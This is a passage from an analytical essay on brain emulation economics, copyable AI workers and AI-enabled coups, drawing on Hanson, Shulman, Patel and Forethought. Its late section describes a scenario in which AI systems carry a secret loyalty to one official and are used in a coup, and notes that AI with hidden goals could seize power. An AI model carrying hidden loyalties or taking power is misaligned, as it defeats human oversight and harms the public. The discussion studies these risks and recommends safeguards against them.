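How much the owner gains depends on whether anyone else can do the same. Suppose lawyers charge $100 an hour, and an emulated lawyer needs a computer that costs $10 an hour to run. A sole owner with a million copies, each working 2,000 hours a year, would make a profit of $180 billion a year if fees stayed at $100. A second owner could undercut the first, and competition might then push the fee down towards $10. To keep its lead, the first owner would have to turn its early profits into a more durable advantage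 before fees fell.

### Hanson's crowded market

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that scientists learn to model small parts of the brain before anyone works out how to build human-level AI. Someone then offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer, who might accept if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy could even borrow the money for its computer and repay the loan from its wages.

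Most uploads might refuse such offers, but a few willing ones are enough to transform the market. They keep making copies until fees fall to the lowest wage any of them will accept. Many human lawyers lose their jobs, even though there are more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one woman. Copies can also retrain for other trades. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs.

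The first uploaded minds certainly gain an advantage from being early, but it is mostly in their number of copies. Each copy earns little more than it needs to keep running, and much of what it earns may go to its lenders. People who own shares in those lenders get richer, whether or not they upload themselves. In this scenario the gains go to many investors, and there is no reason for any one of them to end up in charge.

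Hanson doesn't expect the uploads to seize power either. Like Bostrom's conspirators, they would have reason to fear each other. Hanson thinks they would be least likely to revolt if they lived and traded among ordinary people, and more likely to revolt if governments taxed them heavily or treated them as property.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting world, in which emulations dominate the economy and some humans live at its edges on income from their investments. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest post about the book, calls this too optimistic, because clever uploads should find a way to take the humans' income. Hanson had answered this worry in 1994 by asking why our children don't refuse to pay for our pensions. The comparison is not very reassuring, since pensioners can vote and were once useful to the people who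 now support them. But even if the uploads did take everything, they might go on competing with each other.

Hanson's assumption of competition is the weak point when his argument is applied to the question of a lasting lead. In a footnote, he specifies that there must be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep their wages high. A project that had the only uploads for several years would face no such competition, so it could hold back copies to keep prices up, or use them itself.

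### Copies that trust each other

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that even a competitive market would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could save one member at its most alert, start a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism might think of deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman thinks this use of copies could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour.

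A superorganism could also experiment on itself. It could teach a million copies in different ways, or alter their software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery, then keep the best and delete the rest. Some of the improvements would probably work only on that mind. Shulman points out that the more specific the improvements are to one mind, the more the group's advantage accumulates. This is a good reply to people who expect rivals to catch up by copying, because the method would do little for a rival with a different mind.

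When wages barely cover living costs, a small advantage is enough to drive competitors out. Suppose an ordinary emulation produces $10 worth of work an hour and pays $10 an hour for the computer it runs on. A superorganism whose members each produce $12 worth an hour can offer $11 for the same computer, and the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run.

Perhaps nobody would agree to live this way. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. He acknowledges that the philosophers weren't asked about being deleted while one's copies live on. But even if most people would refuse, a project needs only one talented volunteer with unusual views.

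The most important advantage for political power is trust. The group could test a saved version of one mind as thoroughly as it liked, then make any number of copies with the same loyalties. It would replace each copy soon, before experience could change its values. Conspirators would have much less to fear from each other if they were all copies of the same person. Shulman imagines a government whose army, civil service and police are made up of such copies, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents.

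A state like this might also take risks that others would not. In Shulman's example, a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would consider that a disaster, but a superorganism might not, since it deletes and replaces its members every day and could soon build new hardware for them "using the spoils of war".

The example leaves out how long the attacker would take to recover. A strike that completely destroyed the enemy would leave few spoils, and the attacker would also have lost most of its computers. If its remaining capacity doubled every year, it would need more than three years to recover from a 90 per cent loss, and any third country that stayed out of the war would have that long to take advantage. If capacity doubled every three weeks, recovery would take about ten weeks. Shulman thinks an emulation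 economy might double every few weeks or less, so his example is only as plausible as that growth rate. Emulations might also be easier targets than people. Scientific American notes that in *The Age of Em* they live in a few giant cities, which a few large bombs could destroy.

Superorganisms could help rival states end the race and form a singleton by agreement, without a war and without anyone being first. Shulman describes two states that distrust each other but want to ban some dangerous technology. They could staff a joint inspection team with copies from both sides. The team would have access to everything but could send only short, public messages, and the states would regularly reset its members so they could not carry secrets home. Each side could then let the inspectors in without giving its rival an advantage in war. More states could join until the arrangement covered the world.

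### Hanson's reply

In a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values are common in small groups and rare in large ones. The parts of one brain have more similar values than the members of a family or species, and a firm is more united than a nation. If shared values were as easy to achieve and as useful as Shulman thinks, much larger groups should already have them. Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that can be installed unchanged in every part of a large system. In practice, parts that adapt to different conditions may develop different values, and the differences could be hard to find and correct. Even if emulations made this easier, Hanson would expect somewhat larger groups than today's, and he sees no reason for them to cover the whole world.

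Hanson also thinks that constant resets would waste what the copies learn. Suppose one copy spends a year working in a hospital and another spends it in a shipyard. There may be no way to combine what they have learned in a single mind. If the group keeps only the version that is best on average, that version may be worse at medicine than the hospital copy and worse at shipbuilding than the shipyard copy. Selecting for loyalty could also have drawbacks. Evolution has long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so he predicts that pushing them further would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

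Finally, he argues that emulations can get most of the same benefits from contracts. Before an emulation makes a copy, it can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other families of copies, and they could easily apply the same rules within a family. He does accept that all the workers in some trades might be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result.

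Hanson is persuasive about ordinary business, where contracts work, but he seems to underestimate how easy it would be to check the values of copies. An army has to judge each soldier's loyalty separately, whereas a superorganism can test one saved version and use the result for a million copies. It could keep a separate version for each trade and retest that version whenever it learned new skills, which would slow the superorganism's learning but not stop it.

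Contracts also need someone to enforce them. A copy that agreed to be deleted may change its mind when the time comes, and no court will help a ruler whose generals break their word. So Shulman's argument is strongest for soldiers and police, who matter most to a government that wants to stay in power. It explains well how a regime could secure its own territory, but much less clearly how it would gain control of other states, which could make loyal copies of their own.

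### Why the last missing piece matters

An emulation requires a scan of a brain, a model of how its parts behave, and a computer large enough to run it. How suddenly emulations arrive depends on which of these comes last. Hanson warned in 1994 that delaying uploads could make the change more abrupt and less equal, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a ten-year delay lets the first owner run 32 times as many copies for the same money.

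Nobody knows how much computing one mind needs. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, in a 2008 study of what emulation would require, put the most likely range at 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second, as Sotala reports. The table shows what a cluster that performs 2 × 10^20 operations a second could do across that range:

| Operations a second needed for one mind | What the cluster can run |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 200 minds at normal speed |
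| 10^20 | 2 minds at normal speed |
| 10^22 | 1 mind at a fiftieth of normal speed |
| 10^25 | 1 mind at a 50,000th of normal speed |

In the last row, the emulation would take almost 14 hours to simulate one second of thought. It would be a scientific triumph, but too slow to be a useful worker. Anyone else with a scan and a brain model could wait for better computers too, and everyone would have years to prepare.

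If the brain model comes last, the computers needed to run it will already exist when a laboratory succeeds. At the low end of the range, the laboratory could start 200 copies on this one cluster on the first day, and thousands more if it could rent other clusters. The takeoff would be short, so by Bostrom's reasoning a lead of a few months would count for more. But the lead would also be easier to lose, because a rival would need only the model to do the same, and a spy or a departing employee could take it.

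In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) agree with Hanson that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also think, less confidently, that it would help to scan brains before scientists fully understand them. Many scans might then be ready when the brain model was finished, and the first emulations would come from many people instead of one or two.

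### Stolen minds and stolen computers

Emulations need computing time to run, so computer security would affect who could grow. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states. A group that could break into other people's data centres could expand its workforce without paying for it, and the victims might have to strike back or steal computing time themselves.

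How serious this is depends again on how much computing power a mind needs. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hacked personal computers, assuming that each copy needed 10^13 operations a second and that personal computers had become a hundred times as powerful as in 2012. If an emulation needed 10^18, the same computers would provide only about an eighth of the power to run one, even if they could exchange data fast enough. A thief would have to take over large data centres, whose owners would be much more likely to notice.

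The theft of an emulation would hurt the leader more than the loss of some computing time. Hanson points out that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies. A rival state would get a trained worker without scanning anyone. If copies of the stolen mind staffed the leader's army, the rival could also test lies and threats on it, resetting it after each failure, until one worked. A superorganism is trustworthy because its members are alike, so they would all be vulnerable to the same trick.

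Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour publishing emulation research openly. They think openness would make emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, and may make it more dangerous if they can't. Publishing would also remove much of the first mover's lead, since others would have the same methods.

### Where brain emulation stands

Scientists are still a long way from emulating a person. The most thorough survey of the field is by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. This is how far the wiring maps have got:

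| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Female brain and male central nervous system |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, less than 0.0001% of the brain |

Even some of the maps in the table are unfinished. In the human sample, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Current mouse projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain.

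A complete map would not be enough either, because it shows which neurons connect but little about how strongly they affect each other or how that changes with experience. Measuring this requires recordings from living brains, and the best simultaneous recordings cover only about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in the roundworm. Scientists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for nearly four decades and still can't emulate the worm faithfully. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms.

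Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which may reproduce only the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style very well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. Similarly, models based on the fly's wiring already predict how some of its circuits control feeding and grooming, but such a model could make a virtual fly walk convincingly and still be unable to learn as a fly does.

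Eon Systems, which announced a fly emulation in March 2026, has to meet this standard. Good walking or grooming in a virtual body would be weak evidence, because a program can produce it in many ways. Better evidence would be that silencing particular neurons in the model has the same effect as in real flies, tested against experiments that nobody used to build the model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo, describes the emulation of a whole fly as still out of reach. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, owns shares in Eon, though the survey is cautious about what fly models have achieved.

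Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The short version of the survey projects that the price will approach $1 per neuron by about 2030, which would bring the total to $86 billion. Most of the saving has to come from automatic checking. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

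Emulations of fly-sized brains might arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. Schons's optimistic guess is that a human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, though he says he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. A project on that scale would be hard to hide and might well be international, like the Human Genome Project. But a single company or state could afford it, since Anthropic already spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. The first to succeed could keep a lead for some time, because a rival would have to repeat slow laboratory work unless it stole the results.

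### How many minds the first owner could run

The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human emulation needs about 10^19 operations a second, close to the low end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range. Memory is the harder requirement, because the computer needs 1 to 3 million gigabytes to keep track of every synapse, or connection between neurons. Splitting the emulation across thousands of chips makes this possible, but the chips then have to exchange results constantly.

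*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip. At the central figure of 20,000, it would cost about $40,000 an hour. It could run at most about five times as fast as a person, because all the chips must finish simulating each tenth of a millisecond of brain activity before any can start on the next. The largest simulation so far used 14,000 chips and a much simpler model of neurons, and it ran at about 1/120 of normal speed.

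The memo estimates that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. With all of them, the owner of the first emulation could run 2,000 copies, which at five times human speed would do the thinking of 10,000 people. With 1 per cent of the chips, the owner could run 20 copies, which would do the thinking of 100 people, and hiring 100 people would be much cheaper. A workforce of that size would be far too small to form one of Shulman's police forces or to double an economy in weeks.

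The present situation fits neither simple case. Data on the brain will probably be the last missing piece, as in the sudden version of the argument, but hardware isn't yet abundant enough to make success overwhelming, though it might be by the 2040s. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, an hour of emulation would cost about $156 after 20 years, less than the $200 an hour that the memo assumes for a senior professional. Hanson's market could then begin. All these figures are rough. An AI model helped write the memo and produced most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations.

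### Would it be safer to have uploads first?

Some people hope for uploads before advanced AI because an emulation would start out with human values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says that emulation would not be a stable end point but may help people build safe AI. For example, many copies of a careful researcher could work on how to control an AI before anyone built one that was hard to control.

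*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that research powerful enough to produce helpful emulations would first produce powerful partial ones. A laboratory might work out how the brain learns long before it could reproduce a particular person, and could use that knowledge to build a new kind of AI without human values. The post is somewhat more favourable to mapping the brain's wiring, which need not reveal how the brain learns. If the objection is right, being first to upload a mind might also bring less of an advantage, because the most valuable discovery might come early and a rival with more chips could use it without emulating anyone.

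The 2026 memo expresses doubt that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can look inside a language model and test it at length. Small chemical changes in a brain can alter someone's personality, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might be "effectively drunk or insane". On the other hand, a volunteer may have behaved well for 50 years, and no AI has a record like that. But the volunteer lived in one body, among people who could say no, so the record would be weaker evidence about what a thousand copies would do if they controlled an army.

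People may not get to choose whether uploads or AGI comes first. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, while the memo predicts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Uploads would come first only if AI progress stalled or governments agreed to stop it for long enough.

### If advanced AI comes first

Advanced AI could speed up emulation, but not without limit. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long the remaining steps would take even with AI far better than people at research:

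- Learning how neurons change with experience would take 3 to 12 months, partly because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
- Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months.
- Scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4.

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they take 7 to 20 months. According to the memo, six months is possible if everything works the first time, but more than a year is more likely. If AI capability kept doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, while the emulation would still be about as clever as the person it came from.

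An emulation would also be very expensive to run. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading 2026 AI model. Simplifying the emulation could make it much cheaper. One estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities, without reproducing its biology, is only 10^15 operations a second, roughly a thousandth of the memo's estimate for a detailed emulation. But AI designers can use any such shortcut too, and they don't have to preserve the rest of the person. AI would already provide the labour that made Hanson's uploads so valuable.

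Shulman's argument would hold up better than Hanson's, but it would apply to AI instead of uploads. Developers can already run many copies of one saved model and delete them when a job is done. If they could also make the model reliably loyal, a leader could have the uniform workforce Shulman describes without uploading anyone.

Uploading could reproduce a particular person, which AI could not do. A ruler who had already used AI to gain a lasting lead might want to be emulated to avoid ever passing that lead to a successor. At $40,000 an hour, running the emulation would cost about $350 million a year, which a government could easily afford. Many dictatorships have softened or collapsed after the dictator died, so uploading might do more to prolong one person's rule than to establish it.

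A ruler who was uploaded would be taking a considerable risk. The scan destroys the brain, and most existing brain models leave out learning, so an emulation built on the same principles could not form new memories. One that learned by slightly wrong rules might gradually turn into somebody else. The ruler would also have to trust whoever ran the computer not to pause the emulation, alter it or start a second copy.

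## Can AI assistance let one person fill every role?

The ruler in Shulman's example replaces soldiers and police with copies of one uploaded person. AI might let someone do without other people much sooner, and without uploading anybody. There are three separate arguments for this:

- An AI assistant gives one person the skills of any specialist.
- Anyone who can copy an AI worker can fill every post in an organisation for the price of the computing.
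- A ruler or executive with loyal AI staff no longer needs the consent of soldiers, officials and employees.

The arguments depend on AI having different qualities. An assistant that makes mistakes can still be useful if its user catches them. An AI worker has to do a whole job with little help. An AI soldier or official may not need to be better than a human one, as long as it obeys.

### Why experts hire other people

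Suppose an engineer who charges $200 an hour could do her accounts twice as fast as a bookkeeper who charges $40 an hour. Each hour she spent on the accounts would save her $80 in bookkeeping fees but lose her $200 in engineering fees, so she hires the bookkeeper. Economists call this comparative advantage. It can pay to hire someone who is worse than you at everything, because your time is worth more elsewhere.

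An AI assistant changes her decision only if it helps more with some tasks than with others. If it makes her ten times as fast at bookkeeping and no faster at engineering, an hour on the accounts saves her $800, and she no longer needs the bookkeeper. If it also makes her ten times as fast at engineering, and her fees don't fall, an hour of engineering earns her $2,000 and she should keep hiring the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper may also get an AI assistant and charge less for the same accounts.

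One person also has limited time. Even if she does every job ten times as fast, she can replace only about ten people, and a large hospital employs thousands. Better skills can therefore make her much more independent without letting her fill every role.

### Workers that anyone can copy

An AI worker takes up the engineer's time only when she supervises it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that once AI can do nearly anything a person can, filling a post will cost only as much as the computing. Google could then copy an AI engineer a million times, though it can't hire a million people as good as its best engineers. It could also replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such companies would work.

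If he is right, the scarce thing is computing power instead of the expert's time. Suppose that in one hour a rented computer can do either ten hours' worth of bookkeeping or five hours' worth of engineering. The table shows what it costs to replace an hour of each person's work:

| Rent for one hour of computing | To replace an hour of bookkeeping | To replace an hour of engineering |
|---|---|---|
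| $1,000 | $100 | $200 |
| $400 | $40 | $80 |
| $50 | $5 | $10 |

An hour of computing replaces $1,000 worth of engineering but only $400 worth of bookkeeping, so the better-paid engineer faces competition first in this example. At a rent of $1,000, the computer costs as much as the engineer for the same work, but the $40 bookkeeper is still much cheaper. The bookkeeper stays cheaper until the rent falls to $400. At $50, nobody would hire either of them at their old rates.

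The economist Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. Chips would remain scarce, so their owners would use them for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. Steve Newman disagrees in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, pointing out that few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. Explaining a job to a person might also take longer than having an AI do it, and the remaining jobs might change too quickly for people to retrain.

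Smith accepts that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could no longer afford food, but he expects governments to prevent this. Newman replies that Smith is then relying on politics instead of economics, which seems right. Comparative advantage implies that it pays to hire a person at some wage, but in the last row of the table that wage is $5 an hour for the bookkeeper.

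How long Smith's argument would hold depends on the price of computing. If AI became 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Tadepalli estimates, and the rent stayed at $1,000, the cost of replacing an hour of bookkeeping would fall from $100 to $5 in a little over three years. But a computer that does more work is worth more to rent, so the rent might rise and keep people employed longer.

Patel also asks why the first company to automate everything wouldn't take over the whole economy. He expects companies to become much larger, because copies of one AI can work together far more easily than people can, but he doubts that a single giant company is inevitable. A company learns from its profits and losses whether its plans are good, and one that had absorbed all its customers and competitors could follow bad plans for a long time without noticing. He also expects data and intellectual property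 to become more valuable. A car maker could copy an engineer as good as Tesla's, but not the millions of hours of driving data that Tesla used to train its software.

### What people with AI have managed so far

Some of the best evidence that an assistant can replace a colleague comes from an experiment at Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe how 791 of the company's professionals spent a day in 2024 working on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

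| | Gain in quality over one person without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would put the average proposal ahead of about 64 per cent of those by people working alone without AI. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, and giving that person a partner made almost no difference. AI also made the proposals more balanced. Without it, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones.

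These were early ideas, though, and nobody had to manufacture the product or persuade shops to stock it. The participants also averaged 10 to 12 years at the company, so they understood the problems they were working on.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves a series of procedures used in virology. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

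That is four people against five, too few to show whether AI helped. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group got further through the procedures, and 69 per cent of them learned to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. But the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as the others. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

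AI helps novices more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5 per cent to over 17. That is a large improvement, but someone with that score would still be a very poor biologist. Newer models might do better in both studies.

### One programmer and 64 copies

The most impressive case of one person doing a team's work comes from programming. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found the Rust version inside Anthropic's coding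 tool and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At Anthropic's public prices, the computing cost about $165,000. If each engineer works 2,000 hours a year, that is $27.50 per hour of work replaced. Sumner's own time would add about $4 to that hourly figure if he worked 12 hours a day and his time was worth $200 an hour.

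If all work were like this, someone could fill 1,000 posts for about $55 million a year in computing, compared with $400 million for people paid $200 an hour. Few people have $55 million a year to spend, so copyable workers would most benefit those who were already rich or could persuade investors to pay.

Translating Bun was also unusually suitable work for AI. The old program specified what the new one should do, and a suite of more than a million tests could check whether it did. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then monitored the work for most of the 11 days. When the copies began to undo each other's changes, he knew how to fix their instructions. He also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral source for the estimate that the work would have taken three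 engineers a year.

The gains are much smaller in ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adopting every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, increased coding activity by 180 per cent. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and software releases by 30 per cent.

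Developers might adopt AI just before starting a large project, which would exaggerate its effect on coding. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were diverging beforehand, and the timing of adoption would not explain the fall from 180 per cent to 30. They think the fall occurs because people still have to review and release the code. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. If AI output and human effort start with equal weight at one stage of the work, even unlimited code raises that stage's output by only 26 per cent.

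Sumner avoided most of this delay because the tests did much of the checking and nobody had to decide what to build. One person filling every role in a company would have to make many such decisions, often in fields without test suites.

### Judging work you can't do

Sumner couldn't have read all the new code. At ten lines a minute, the million lines the translation added would have taken him about 42 working weeks. Besides running the tests, he had at least two other copies of Claude check each piece of code for mistakes without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

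Using copies to check copies works less well if they all tend to miss the same mistakes. If two independent reviewers each miss a tenth of the mistakes, only 1 in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same tenth, the second reviewer adds nothing. The translation introduced 19 known faults, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Several copies of one model could easily misread such code in the same way.

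Nineteen faults is a good result for a project of this size, but software often fails quickly and visibly, while a mistake in a contract or a medical treatment may go unnoticed for years. If copies of one model filled every role, they might make the same mistake in the legal department, the accounts and the factory at once. Models from different developers would probably share fewer blind spots, though they learn from much of the same text.

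At Procter & Gamble, the assistant mostly improved the ideas people had to choose from and did not help them choose better. Someone with no training in a field may be unable to tell the best of ten proposals from the worst, and generating another 90 won't help. For now, experts with too much to do may gain the most from AI.

Supervision also takes time. If each post needs three minutes of attention a day, one person can oversee 160 posts in eight hours. A larger company would need AI managers. Patel expects these to serve the company more faithfully than human managers, because they would all be copies with the same aims. But he also expects a worse problem between AI executives who know everything and shareholders who know almost nothing. The owner would be in charge of every post but would not know whether the AIs were doing a good job.

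### Physical work and the law

Most organisations also need people to lift, repair and build things. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. But robots still can't do every physical task as well as people. Until they can, someone with unlimited AI workers would also have to hire human ones. Those workers' wages might even rise, because the AI would produce so many more plans and designs for them to carry out.

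The law also limits how much one person can do alone. Owning a good AI doesn't give someone the legal right to operate on patients, and the founder of a listed company can't audit its accounts. Governments can change these rules, but some exist to stop one person from filling every role.

Someone whose staff are all AIs rented from one company depends on that company far more than most employers depend on any employee. The company could raise its prices, forbid some kinds of work or go out of business. A person could avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own chips, but their AI would then be several months behind the best.

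### When everyone has the same assistant

An AI assistant that everyone has doesn't give anyone a lead. If one law firm prepares ten cases a month and its rival prepares eight, and AI makes both three times as fast, they prepare 30 and 24. Clients may get cheaper lawyers, but the first firm is still only 25 per cent ahead.

AI assistance may even reduce existing leads. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of functions in the programming language Python in the United States, and described the country's lead as modest and shrinking.

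App stores show what can happen when everybody becomes more productive at once. Demirer and colleagues studied four of the largest and found more new apps in most of them since the middle of 2025. But people's total use of new apps in the apps' first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. A person who could now make an app alone was competing for attention with everyone else who could do the same.

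Even if everyone can rent AI staff at the same price, a company with $1 billion to spend can rent ten times as many as a company with $100 million. The richer company could already hire more workers, but with AI it could add skilled labour without having to find and train people.

Access to AI that rivals lack is a better route to a lead. Sumner translated Bun with a version of Claude that Anthropic released about a month later. Early access like this gives users a head start, but a month is rarely long enough to turn that into lasting dominance. Forethought expects developers to keep their most dangerous systems, such as those that excel at hacking or designing weapons, from the public for much longer. There are good safety reasons for this, but it could leave a few executives and officials with abilities that nobody else has.

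### Power without cooperation

Rulers have always needed other people to fight, govern and work for them, and those people can refuse. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed back power because much of society was so unhappy with their rule. The country couldn't function well without the people who opposed them, but sufficiently advanced AI could replace such people.

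AI could also make it easier to seize power. According to *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh that Davidson finds persuasive, soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid killing each other. Coup plotters therefore try to convince soldiers that the coup has already succeeded, perhaps by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals support it. If nobody objects, the claim becomes true, so a small part of the army can be enough to take power.

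A commander wouldn't have to persuade robots designed to obey him. Davidson thinks it might be enough to control 10 per cent of a country's military AI if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A head of state could reasonably argue that the armed forces are supposed to follow his orders. Forethought worries that a government might accept this in a hurry during a war and leave unclear what the robots should do when an order is illegal.

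Giving everyone the same assistant is less of a safeguard here than in business. Forethought argues that if everyone had powerful AI, different groups could keep each other in check, which is plausible for political strategy or computer security. But a citizen with the same AI adviser as the president still has no army, so the outcome depends on who controls the robots.

The ruler would also have to be sure of that control. Forethought describes a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, who runs the American government's AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, and has it build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, including the army's. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, robots surround the White House. The president had given up the protection of soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, and the AI systems that replaced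 them were loyal to Reeves.

An AI might also be loyal to nobody. Forethought thinks a coup that relied on AI with hidden goals could work at first, until the AI took power for itself. A careful ruler might keep some human soldiers in case the AI betrayed him, but then he would still need their consent. Doubts about loyalty would therefore slow a prudent leader more than one who was reckless or already expected to be overthrown.

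Rulers could probably do without some groups much sooner than others. AI can already do much of the work of reading messages or drafting propaganda, so a government may need fewer informers and clerks well before it can replace electricians and miners. Even if a regime had automated its secret police, the workers who keep the power stations and data centres running could still bring it down by striking. Strikes would lose most of their force once robots did those workers' jobs too.

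Forethought recommends that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and ensure that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. Dividing control seems more reliable than training AI to obey the law, because in a crisis the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what the law requires. But a leader with enough support could remove either safeguard before it constrained him.

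Loyal AI staff could also make a national lead last longer. Davidson thinks a country needs to ban technology sales to outgrow the rest. An elected government might lose the next election over such a ban, but a ruler who no longer needed anyone's consent could keep the ban in place for decades.

### Specialise now or wait?

Waiting for AI to supply every skill instead of learning a difficult trade is a poor way to get ahead, because everyone else would have the same assistant, including people who had trained. The person who waited would also have earned less in the meantime and would be worse at judging what the AI produced.

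A better reason for caution is that the training might not pay for itself in time. Suppose a three-year course costs $120,000 in fees and lost wages and raises someone's pay by $30,000 a year. The student needs four years of work to recover the cost, which is seven years from the start of the course. If AI wipes out the extra pay five years after the start, the student has recovered only half the cost. A six-month course that costs $20,000 and brings the same raise would pay for itself 14 months after it starts.

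Uncertainty about AI favours shorter training and skills that stay useful even if AI does part of the job. Learning to judge work in a field is probably safer than learning to produce routine work that a computer can check. Hands-on skills also look fairly safe for now, though robots could change that. Long training for work done entirely on a screen is the riskiest choice, but it may still be worth it for someone who enjoys the subject or can earn money while learning.

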